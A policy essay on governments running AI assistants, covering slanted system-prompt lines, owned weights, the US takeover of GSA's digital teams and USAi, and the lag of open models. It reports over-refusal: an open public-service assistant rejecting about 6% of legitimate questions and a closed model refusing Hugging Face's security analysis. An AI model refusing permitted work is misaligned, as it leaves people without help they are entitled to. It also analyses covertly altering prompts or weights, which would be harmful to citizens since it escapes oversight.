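DINUM reported that users in the pilot sent L'Assistant about 50 messages each in six months. Suppose a million officials used it at that rate, and someone added this line to the system prompt they all share: "When summarising a complaint about a public service, begin with its weakest points." The line would accompany about 50 million messages in six months.

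Most messages would have nothing to do with complaints, so the line would rarely affect the reply. DITP found that 70.9% of uses in the pilot asked L'Assistant to produce something, such as a draft, a summary or a translation. At that rate, 50 million messages would produce about 35 million pieces of work. Assuming one in a hundred of them summarised a complaint, the line could slant about 350,000 summaries. This estimate may be too high, because people who join a pilot are probably keener on AI than the average official, and because models do not follow every instruction reliably, especially in long conversations.

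DINUM's guide for public servants requires human validation of AI output, so an official is supposed to check each summary. But if a summary begins with a complaint's weakest points and every sentence is accurate, an official who checks it against the file would find nothing to correct, although the order of the points might still influence her decision.

### The same instruction as a circular

A minister could seek the same result from a million officials by sending a circular telling them to begin every summary with the complaint's weaknesses. Ministries would pass it down through several layers of managers, who would interpret it differently. Lawyers could advise against it and unions could object. An official could leak it to a newspaper, delay, carry on as before or resign. The refusals over Nixon's "enemies list" mattered because he needed officials to carry out the audits.

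French experience suggests that circulars about software take effect over months. In January 2026 the prime minister issued one in support of Visio, the state's own videoconferencing tool. Schaer reported in April that the number of participants had quadrupled in four months to nearly 400,000. That is quick for an administration, but far slower than changing a prompt, which affects every user at their next conversation.

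An earlier circular told administrations to keep sensitive data on trusted clouds. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, argued that administrations moved only once parliament had put the principle into law. His example was the state's health data platform, which began new projects with Microsoft in early 2025 although ministers had said its hosting should change. Schaer replied that most ministries had followed the circular. They can both be right, because only the law covered the platform's legal status. The social affairs ministries still use Microsoft's Office 365, under an exemption for a project they began before the circular.

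These orders concerned the purchase and use of software, so they are weak evidence of how many officials would resist an order to treat complainants unfairly. But they suggest that a written order from the prime minister takes months to work and leaves exceptions. In the health data case, the delay also held back a lawful policy meant to protect patients. A government might reasonably want some instructions to take effect faster.

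A person still has to edit the system prompt. An engineer who dislikes the change can object, leak it or resign, just as a caseworker could. But there may be only five engineers who can make the edit, and a minister needs only one of them to agree. The restraint that a million people once provided then depends on a small team and on whoever has the power to replace its members.

### Inspecting the instruction afterwards

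A prompt can be much easier to investigate than an order given to people, because a minister may never write the order down. She can remark to a senior official that too many complaints succeed, and he can hint at this to each of his managers in different words. An inspector would then find no document containing the instruction, and the officials may sincerely disagree about whether they received one.

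A system prompt has exact wording, so if the team keeps a version history under individual accounts, an inspector can find out who added a particular line and when. She can then run the model on 400 complaints, with and without that line, and measure how the summaries change. The same test isn't possible with a department of officials, who can't redo their work as if they had never heard a minister's remark.

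Whether an inspector can trace a change to the prompt depends on how administrators set up the system beforehand. If they keep the prompt in a text box that overwrites the old version, the earlier wording is lost, and if they share one account, the inspector cannot tell which of them made the change. If the log stores each summary without the version of the prompt that produced it, the inspector cannot tell which citizens the change affected. A prompt is also easier to keep secret than a circular sent to a million officials, because it can affect all of them without any of them having read it.

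### What owning the weights adds

A government that rents its model can still choose among models, write the system prompt, select documents, route requests, add filters and keep logs. Japan's Digital Agency could add the line about complaints to Gennai's instructions while its officials used Claude, with much the same effect as in L'Assistant. The vendor might object if it noticed, but it might not be able to see the prompt, and an instruction to mention weaknesses first is unlikely to breach any usage policy.

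If a government owns the weights, its staff can also retrain the model, replace the weights file or adjust the model's internal calculations while it writes, without a vendor's consent. Altered weights affect every application that uses them, whereas a filter or an instruction affects only one. An inspector who reads only the prompts would not detect the change.

A government that runs the model itself also loses a possible source of independent records. A vendor that runs the model may keep records that the ministry cannot edit, although it may delete them after a few weeks or promise not to keep them at all. When the model, the gateway and the logs all run on government machines, the same administrators may be able to change a setting and erase the record of the change.

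A government that has kept its old weights can reconstruct how the model handled a past request. If a court asks in 2029 why a 2026 summary left out a psychiatrist's letter, the agency can rerun the request with the same weights, prompt and documents.

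## What happens when political leaders take over the in-house AI team?

In early 2025 the Trump administration took over two of the US government's digital teams, closed one, and sped up work on an internal chatbot that officials had already begun to build. The chatbot grew into a platform that more than 25 agencies use, and a year later the government removed one company's models from it in a single day. The case shows how quickly leaders can replace the people who run an AI system, but much less about self-hosted weights, because the chatbot ran on rented models.

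### Two teams in six weeks

The US Digital Service was a White House team that recruited technologists, many from companies such as Google and Amazon, to work with agencies for about two years at a time. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it by executive order, and it became the home of DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the order told the team to carry out "the President's DOGE Agenda" by modernising federal software. Some of the Digital Service's founders and staff said that Musk and his allies had "weaponized" a nonpartisan office.

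The second team belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services and manages buildings for other agencies. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla employee, became head of its technology division. In remarks that FedScoop obtained, he told staff that he would cut the division by half and keep only work that law and policy required, that the administration considered critical, and that GSA's leaders had prioritised to match the administration's aims.

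GSA shut down 18F, a consultancy inside that arm. According to *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025), 18F was perhaps best known for helping the tax service build a free filing website. At about one in the morning on 1 March 2025, Shedd emailed its staff that GSA had identified the office as "non-critical". Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) puts the dismissals at about 85, and Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) at around 90. The staff replied on their own website, which Willison quotes in *18f.org*. They called themselves "non-partisan civil servants", recalled that Shedd had described them as "the gold standard" of their field, and said GSA had locked them out.

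### A chatbot built on rented models

The GSAi chatbot project predated the new leadership. Shedd told a staff meeting that it was "not new at all", according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly seeking to develop ‘GSAi’ government chatbot* (2025). He said the new part was the prospect of building the whole system in-house and very quickly. GSA had first considered Google's Gemini but decided it did not meet the requirements.

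About 150 staff tested GSAi in February 2025. In March DOGE extended it to about 1,500, roughly an eighth of GSA's staff. Later that month GSA opened it to all employees, as FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* reports. One early user told Wired that the tool was "about as good as an intern".

Only GSAi's interface was in-house. It used Claude Haiku 3.5 by default and also offered Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*. The Claude models are proprietary. Llama has open weights, but GSA got the models through a managed service, meaning that a supplier ran them for the agency. GSAi therefore resembled the first of the four arrangements, a model rented through a vendor's service.

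Nolan's report could suggest otherwise, since it says the tool had reportedly been "fine-tuned" to make it safe for government use. But in the original Wired article, as reposted in beSpacific's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers*, a GSA worker calls the tool "tailored", which could mean only that it had a system prompt and some filters.

An official told FedScoop that staff were not supposed to use the first version for official decisions and that it had no access to GSA's own knowledge bases. But GSA did log their prompts. It was dismissing staff at the time, and federal workers feared that DOGE might use AI to monitor them, so employees who expected to lose their jobs had good reason to be careful about what they typed.

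### From GSAi to USAi

By the middle of 2025 GSA had added models from OpenAI and Google and was planning to offer the system to other agencies, FedScoop reported. GSA launched the resulting system, USAi, in August 2025 for all civilian agencies and the Defense Department. In FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, an official calls GSA a "curator of sorts" that decides which models to offer, mainly American ones. Before GSA offers a model, one of its teams checks it for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and tests whether it withstands attacks.

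These checks examine the vendor's model, so they would not catch a slant that GSA introduced afterwards. GSA could introduce one because its departments built the platform and the agency still runs it. The platform gives a small group inside one agency several of the control points that in France belong to DINUM and the ministries.

That group's reach has grown. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. On 29 September Trump also ordered the creation of America.gov, a website where the public will ask questions in plain language and complete some transactions. GSA will administer it with the White House budget office and the National Design Studio, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. Agencies are to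 keep control of their own records.

GSA's technology arm has also moved closer to the White House. In February 2026 Shedd left for a post in fraud prevention. Greg Barbaccia replaced him in an acting capacity while remaining federal chief information officer at the budget office, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. Barbaccia thus led one of the two GSA groups that had built the platform while working for the budget office, which writes the rules on political neutrality in federal AI.

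USAi was free for its first year. Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus usage costs, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi*. A paying agency can threaten to leave, which gives it some influence over how GSA runs the platform. But if it left, it would have to do its own buying and testing, the "boring" work that GSA offers to take over, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026).

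### Removing Claude in a day

On 27 February 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's usage policy, Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that he gave agencies that already relied on it six months to stop. GSA removed Claude from USAi the same day. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said in a GSA statement that the agency stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize" national security work.

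The order changed what State Department officials could learn from their chatbot. The department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, an older model from OpenAI, and an internal document warned that the chatbot's information now stopped at May 2024, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. The switch made the assistant worse at part of its job, although the department hadn't changed any model's weights. A diplomat who asked about a government formed in 2025, for example, would have had to supply the facts herself.

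GSA had designed its chatbot not to depend on one vendor, which is the same idea as the French "power strip". As a side effect, which Amiel did not mention, this design lets a political leader order a supplier out with little disruption. If USAi had run only on Claude, GSA would probably have needed some of those six months.

Within weeks of the removal, on 26 March, a federal judge in California paused the president's order, and GSA announced that it was restoring Claude. In October, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, GSA signed a new agreement that gives agencies 40% off the price of Claude, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The judge could act because the order was public and the company it harmed had the money to sue. By contrast, a new line in USAi's system prompt would have no obvious victim,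 and the people it affected might never learn of it.

### Altered answers and faster cuts

FedScoop, Fortune, Engadget and SiliconANGLE do not report any politically altered answers in their coverage of GSAi and USAi. This doesn't show that nobody altered them, because the articles covered who had the tool, which models it used and what it cost, and none describes a test for political slant. Someone would have to run paired requests through USAi, as in the transport ministry example, to find out whether its answers are slanted.

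One recent order shows how a political instruction could openly reach the system prompt. On 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. By 16 October, GSA's *SI governance* page listed a "Chief SI Officer", although some of its links still said "AI". This was a change to a website, and there is no sign that GSA gave its models the same instruction. But officials use USAi to draft documents that the order covers, so adding the rule to the system prompt would be a natural step. It would also be lawful, and anyone could look up where the rule came from.

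DOGE seems to have been interested in AI mainly as a way to cut costs. Shedd described GSAi as a "centralized place for contracts so we can run analysis on them". According to SiliconANGLE, the Washington Post reported that DOGE was already using other AI software to analyse the Education Department's contracts and financial documents, and that it planned to do the same at many agencies. GSAi could not do this kind of analysis when it was released, because it had no access to GSA's data and staff had been told in a memo not to enter nonpublic information.

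Using AI in this way does not require a disloyal model. Suppose a team asks an honest model to list every training contract that an agency could end without a penalty. The model produces an accurate list of 300, and the team cancels them all in an afternoon. Finding those contracts by reading the files would once have taken months. An inspector who examined the model's weights, the prompt and the answers would find nothing wrong. Any fault would lie in the team's decision to cancel the contracts and in how little time anyone had to object.

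GSAi may have helped the cuts indirectly. The Wired report quotes someone who asked whether handing out AI would be used to justify more layoffs, and Nolan suggests something similar. The official who spoke to FedScoop said GSA was judging the tool by how many people used it, not by how many workers it replaced. The official's account is plausible, because GSA had decided on many of the dismissals before most of its staff could use the chatbot.

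### The order against "woke AI"

The administration has also tried to control the politics of federal AI through published rules. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It bars agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas" and gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

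The order sets two principles, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates for agencies. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

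A developer that trained its model to favour one party would break the principle if it kept the preference secret, but under that exception it might comply if it displayed the preference on screen. The principle is addressed to developers, so it does not clearly cover an agency that rents a neutral model and adds its own slanted system prompt.

The budget office's guidance, issued in December 2025, turns the principles into contract terms. Agencies must ask every vendor for its usage policy, a description of the model, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For more sensitive uses they can ask for more, including:

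- the vendor's system prompts and filters;
- results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political subjects;
- any training that took place outside the United States;
- any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations.

A vendor of a Chinese model would have to disclose what it did to uphold "core socialist values", and a European vendor would have to disclose the changes it made to comply with EU law. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

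The guidance requires less where an agency has the most power over a model. Agencies do not have to apply the principles to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, although they should check such models before use. An agency that develops its own model should document the training, the evaluations and the built-in controls, but the guidance does not require it to publish any of this. The guidance also does not specify whether fine-tuning a downloaded model counts as developing one. A team that retrained gpt-oss on its own files might therefore face fewer questions than a company selling the same agency an unaltered model.

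Agencies have begun to apply the guidance. The Department of Energy (2026) explained it to its purchasing staff in May. In June, GSA proposed a purchasing rule that also refers to "unbiased AI principles". The rule was still a proposal when *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) described the objections to it. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut out of federal contracts any open model whose publisher has no relationship with the government, because the publisher could not fulfil the duties the rule places on it. Palantir objected to being responsible for other companies' models. Others complained that the principles were too vague to follow.

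In the order, an elected government openly states what values it wants in its models, much as the transport ministry did in its published rule on rural towns. A later president can repeal the order, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

The order's weakness is that people disagree about what "neutral" means. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology, while many of the civil servants who must apply it would describe the same ideas as fair treatment under the law. Tests do not settle whether a model is neutral, as the conflicting results for Snowdon showed. A vendor with a large federal contract at stake may well decide that the safest model is one that agrees with the government in power.

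### Direction or capture?

Political capture means taking over a unit's staff, leadership or mandate so that it serves those in office more than the law and its remit allow. Americans disagree about whether the events of 2025 went beyond those limits.

The first argument for political direction is that voters chose a president who had promised to shrink the government, which includes its digital teams. Earlier presidents had shaped these teams to suit their own plans, and 18F dated only from the Obama administration. If a group of engineers could keep its projects going against the wishes of every elected leader, no voter could hold it to account. New administrations also routinely replace old policies. In April 2025, the budget office withdrew the previous administration's memos on buying and using AI, and few people would call that capture.

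The case for professional independence rests on what experienced staff do when an order is improper or mistaken. The officials who declined to use Nixon's list of enemies knew the tax laws and had a tradition behind them, while an engineer hired last month by the person giving the order lacks both. Removing experienced staff also disrupts ongoing work. 18F had worked on hundreds of projects by its own count, and its staff could hardly hand over their work after GSA had locked them out. The next government will inherit whatever they left unfinished, including systems that nobody left knows how to maintain.

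A president's right to set priorities covers closing an office or publishing a rule about neutrality, even if the decision is unwise. It does not cover secret instructions that make a benefits assistant play down lawful claims, because voters cannot judge instructions they don't know about. Staff have good grounds to refuse an unlawful order but much weaker grounds to resist a lawful programme they dislike. By this standard, most of what the administration is known to have done to the digital teams looks like direction rather than capture. The removal of Claude comes closest to capture because Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation, although the appeals court's later ruling leaves the law unsettled.

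Even lawful direction can make later capture easier. Once experienced staff have gone, fewer people would recognise an improper instruction, and those who remain have seen what can happen to a team that leaders consider non-critical.

### Who appoints, dismisses and pays

Other countries' digital teams have no more formal independence than an ordinary government office. France's DINUM and Britain's Incubator for AI (i.AI) differ from the American teams mainly in the protection their staff have.

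| | GSA's technology arm | DINUM | i.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An office inside GSA | A government decree of 2019 | A team inside a ministry, with no statute of its own |
| Who appoints the head | GSA's leaders, who answer to the president | Probably the council of ministers | The civil service, on merit |
| Who can dismiss staff | GSA's leaders, by abolishing posts | The state, but career officials keep their rank if it abolishes their posts | The ministry as employer |
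| Who sets the budget | GSA, from money voted by Congress and fees from agencies | The government and parliament | The ministry, from money voted by parliament |

Under the French constitution, the council of ministers appoints the directors of central administrations, and the government can remove them at will. DINUM's head probably falls under that rule, in which case a new prime minister could replace her in a week. The government also issued the decree that defines DINUM's powers, and can amend it without a vote in parliament.

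The finance ministry had approached Palantir about software for its financial intelligence unit. At Schaer's hearing at the Assemblée nationale, Latombe asked how DINUM could intervene when the ministry concerned was close to one of its own supervisors. Schaer answered that she could not comment because the decree excludes classified systems from her remit. Latombe suggested that she could still have an opinion.

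French staff below the director have more job security than their American counterparts had. A career civil servant whose post disappears remains a civil servant, and the state must normally find her another job. Specialists on fixed-term contracts don't have this guarantee, and digital teams tend to employ many of them.

British ministers moved i.AI from the Cabinet Office to the science ministry after the 2024 election without needing an act of parliament. But the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires most civil servants to be hired on merit through open competition, and it provides for a code that obliges them to be impartial. A minister therefore could not simply appoint loyal engineers to i.AI. She could bring in special advisers, who are exempt from these rules, but they are not allowed to manage permanent civil servants.

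The American takeover was easy partly because it needed few formal steps. The president could rename the Digital Service with a signature. GSA's acting administrator had not been confirmed by the Senate, as a permanent one must be, and no law required the agency to keep 18F. The teams were also small, so dismissing fewer than a hundred people removed most of the expertise that another agency might have called on for a second opinion.

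Work that a statute required was safer from cuts, because Shedd's test for what to keep started with whether the law required it. Outside security rules also slowed the new leadership. GSA's technology team approved the AI programming tool Cursor, then reversed its decision because the company had no plans to seek the security authorisation that federal agencies require. Much of what the public knows about GSAi came from staff who showed internal memos to reporters, which a team chosen for its loyalty would do less often.

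GSA's dependence on vendors also limited what the new leadership could do, since Shedd's staff could not have retrained Claude without Anthropic's agreement.

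## Do weaker open models force governments to trade control for competence?

Governments do not have to trade control for competence in most of the tasks officials now give an assistant. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the measure, but they can already translate, draft letters and answer questions from official guidance. The lag matters more when a model has to work alone for hours, or when a government faces an opponent with a better model. A government's own approval process can also delay it more than choosing an open model does.

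### How large is the lag?

Capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a stated measure. Evaluators estimate it by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on it. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

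These figures are imprecise. Kimi's score has an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. It would have matched the best closed models of the day at the top of that range, but at the bottom it would have been behind GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has found longer lags. It judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, on a scale where 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points lower solves about 9%. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

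In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 lagged further on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning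 with photos of IKEA furniture.

Raschka (2026) gives the latest estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting the days an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score.

| Evaluator | What the tests cover | Open model | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average of the best | 4 months | May 2026 |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | July 2026 |
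| AISI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Summer 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | Best open models | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Barry | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 |
| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | December 2026 |

Kimi is Chinese and Ergo is American. If Ergo is the best alternative to Chinese models, a government that refuses those models has to accept nearly twice the lag.

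A short lag in months can still leave a large gap in scores. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Both this gap and the 93-day lag could be right if closed models had improved quickly since the end of the summer, because Kimi could then match September's best model and still be far behind November's. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered the standing of Chinese models.

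### Why the estimates differ

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number for the gap doesn't show which capabilities the models have or lack. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support him. The model scored 98.6% on a public mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 41.7% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

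One explanation is that developers can train on material resembling public tests, but not on tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party services, some of which run the models badly. This can't explain the PortBench result, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The mathematics test may have been too easy to separate the models.

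A ministry can avoid both problems by testing models on its own machines with its own unpublished files.

### A four-month lag and a year of approval

Suppose the best closed model can finish tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and that this task length doubles every four months. A model *d* months behind can then finish tasks of 16 × 2^(−d/4) hours.

| What the ministry uses | Months behind | Longest task |
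|---|---|---|
| Best closed model, at once | 0 | 16 hours |
| Best open model, at once | 4 | 8 hours |
| Best closed model, after a year of approval | 12 | 2 hours |
| Best open model, after a year of approval | 16 | 1 hour |

On these assumptions, choosing an open model halves the length of task the AI can complete, and spending a year on approval divides it by eight, so doing both leaves a sixteenth. A ministry that rents the best closed model but takes a year to approve it can therefore complete tasks only a quarter as long as one that installs an open model at once.

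The calculation assumes that task length keeps doubling at a steady pace, that open models' general four-month lag also applies to task length, and that approval takes equally long for both kinds of model. Nobody has measured this doubling on administrative work. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, the four-month lag would reduce it to 71% of the original, and the full sixteen months would reduce it to a quarter. At any doubling time, a twelve-month approval delay reduces task length more than a four-month lag does, so openness would be the bigger loss only if approval took less time than the lag.

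Approval gives an agency the time it needs to test whether a stranger can hijack its model with hidden instructions, or whether the model slants its summaries. But the agency can write those tests before the next model appears and then run them in weeks.

Models also age after approval, whether they are open or closed. When the US State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, both closed models, the replacement scored almost 10 points lower on Epoch AI's index. That drop was larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about 3 points higher than GPT-4.1, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

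Gpt-oss is ageing too. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it roughly matched o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025. DINUM, the French digital directorate, was still suggesting gpt-oss to most administrations in October 2026, about 20 months after o3-mini came out. Open models' lag behind closed ones accounts for about six of those months, and the other 14 passed after gpt-oss came out. DINUM may have good reasons for keeping it, since it is cheap to run.

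### The hardware for a large open model

The estimates of capability lag are for the best open models, which a ministry may not be able to afford. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series as K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. The table compares it with two models on DINUM's gateway, assuming one byte per weight and Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The H200 is one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2.

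| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Fewest chips that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 gigabytes | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 gigabytes | 1, with little room to work |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 gigabytes | 20 |

Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so Kimi K3 would need three servers. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, the servers for one copy of the model would cost about €420,000 a year. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the memory but might make the model worse. A smaller model would be less capable but would cost a ministry much less. Lu and colleagues report that the makers of Singapore's SEA-LION reduced their largest model from 70 billion weights to 27 billion after hearing that users in the region could not easily afford the bigger one.

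Kimi K3's licence is a smaller obstacle. Companies that sell access to the model may need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products with enough users must carry its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use, but a public chatbot might have to carry the branding.

### A public service assistant on ten chips

Portugal offers the closest thing to a direct test of an open model on administrative questions. A large technology company provides the government's website, gov.pt, with an assistant that covers more than 2,300 public services. For *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a rival assistant on their own machines, in partnership with the state agency responsible for gov.pt.

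Their system searches a copy of the website. It retrieves up to ten relevant titles, which the model uses to determine whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the system adds up to three documents to the prompt and the model writes an answer. The best version used Gervásio 70B, which researchers in the same group had made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 further on Portuguese text.

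For the test, the researchers took 125 passages from gov.pt as correct answers and wrote a question for each. They added 21 questions that the assistant should decline, such as a request for a cod recipe, and wrote a wordier version of each of the 146 questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched the correct answer.

| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
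|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with documents | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| The gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without documents | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without documents | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Mistral 24B without documents | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| Gervásio 8B with documents | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The top two systems are effectively level. If marks for single answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5, each average has a standard error of 0.12, which is as large as the gap between the two averages on direct questions. The marking may also have favoured the open model, Gervásio 70B, because it derives from Llama 3.3, which marked the answers and might give higher marks to phrasing like its own. Branco and colleagues do not know which model the gov.pt assistant uses, so although the open model matched a real commercial service, it may not match a leading closed model.

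The documents raised Gervásio 70B's score on direct questions by 0.61, more than the 0.24 gap between it and its Llama base. Even with the documents, the version with 8 billion weights stayed more than a point behind. The argument that small models are enough for public services therefore depends on a model with 70 billion weights, about nine times as many as the smaller version.

The open system was also more cautious. It rejected about 6% of legitimate questions as off-topic, which would have left some citizens without help. Of another 61 questions that a public service should not answer, it declined 60, and the gov.pt assistant declined all 61.

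Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but give no price. They ran their load tests on a machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips, which are cheaper than the H200. At an assumed €1 per chip-hour, the machine would cost about €88,000 a year, excluding staff. A typical user waited 23 seconds for about 75 words when 100 people used the system at once, and a minute when 500 did. They also limited the text the model could process at once to about 10,000 tokens, which is more than enough for a page from gov.pt but too little for the benefits agency's sixty-page appeal.

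There is less evidence on legal text, and it comes mainly from a vendor. Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen and greatly improved the model's results on the company's own legal tasks, but few ministries could pay for retraining on that scale.

### Which work needs the best model?

Some administrative tasks, such as writing a letter to confirm an appointment, do not get harder from year to year. Once an open model does such a task well, its lag behind the best models no longer matters for that task, because a better model could improve almost nothing. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A ministry may therefore now be able to do work on an office machine that recently required a leading vendor's model.

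Translation, minutes, routine letters and answers from official guidance are mostly of this kind. *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), written by French inspectors, gives examples of the gains. The legal department of the economic ministries halved the time it spent searching for documents. Officials using document tools on Services publics +, a government service that handles messages from the public, cut the average reply time from 19 days to 3. Good document stores and search software probably contributed as much to these results as the choice of model.

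Summaries of case files are harder to judge, because rare errors matter. Suppose the best closed model omits an important piece of evidence in 1% of appeals and an open one does so in 2%. An official comparing a dozen summaries would see no difference, but over 100,000 appeals the open model would omit important evidence in 1,000 more. These rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure the real ones on its own files. If it found such a gap, it could have a caseworker or a second model check for omitted evidence before it gave up control by switching to a closed model.

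The lag clearly matters now for long technical work. Many administrations want to rewrite old software in a modern programming language, which is close to what PortBench measures, and GLM-5.2 got little more than half of GPT-5.5's score on that test. The gap might also grow as officials hand over longer tasks, as Japan has begun to do with the agents in Gennai. A model can fail at any step, so small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 74% of 30-step tasks, while one that is 97% reliable finishes only 40%.

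When the government faces an opponent, the lag remains a problem even as open models improve. AISI regards the lag in cyber capabilities as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. A government that used only open models would have no such head start, because attackers can download the same ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Tax investigators could face a milder version of this problem if the companies they examine use better models.

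A closed model can also be less useful than an open one if it refuses the work, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack on its own systems.

### Money and staff

Letier and colleagues describe French public spending on AI as low and fragmented. DINUM committed €8.7 million, the ministries committed €26.2 million between 2023 and 2025, and France Travail, the public employment service, committed €18.7 million. DINUM counted more than 140 AI products across the state, so DINUM and the ministries together committed less than €250,000 per product. The inspectors recommend that administrations share chips and hosting, and warn that costs are hard to estimate and often exceed forecasts.

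Lu and colleagues offer a framework for deciding whether to buy or build, in which governments compare options on sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available resources, fit with the national context, and how costs and abilities are changing. It gives no formula for weighing these, so two governments could follow it and reach opposite answers. Its most practical advice is that a government can buy now and build later, as long as it invests a little in tests and small training projects in the meantime, because a team that has never trained a model will find it harder to catch up. The government should also decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a wider capability gap or a vendor's price rise.

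Developers usually publish the computing cost of only the final training run. The framework also counts experiments and failed attempts, which bring the total to between 1.2 and 4 times as much. A public model whose final run cost €12 million might therefore need between €14 million and €48 million in total computing. Qualified people are at least as scarce as chips, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a very large model by months or years.

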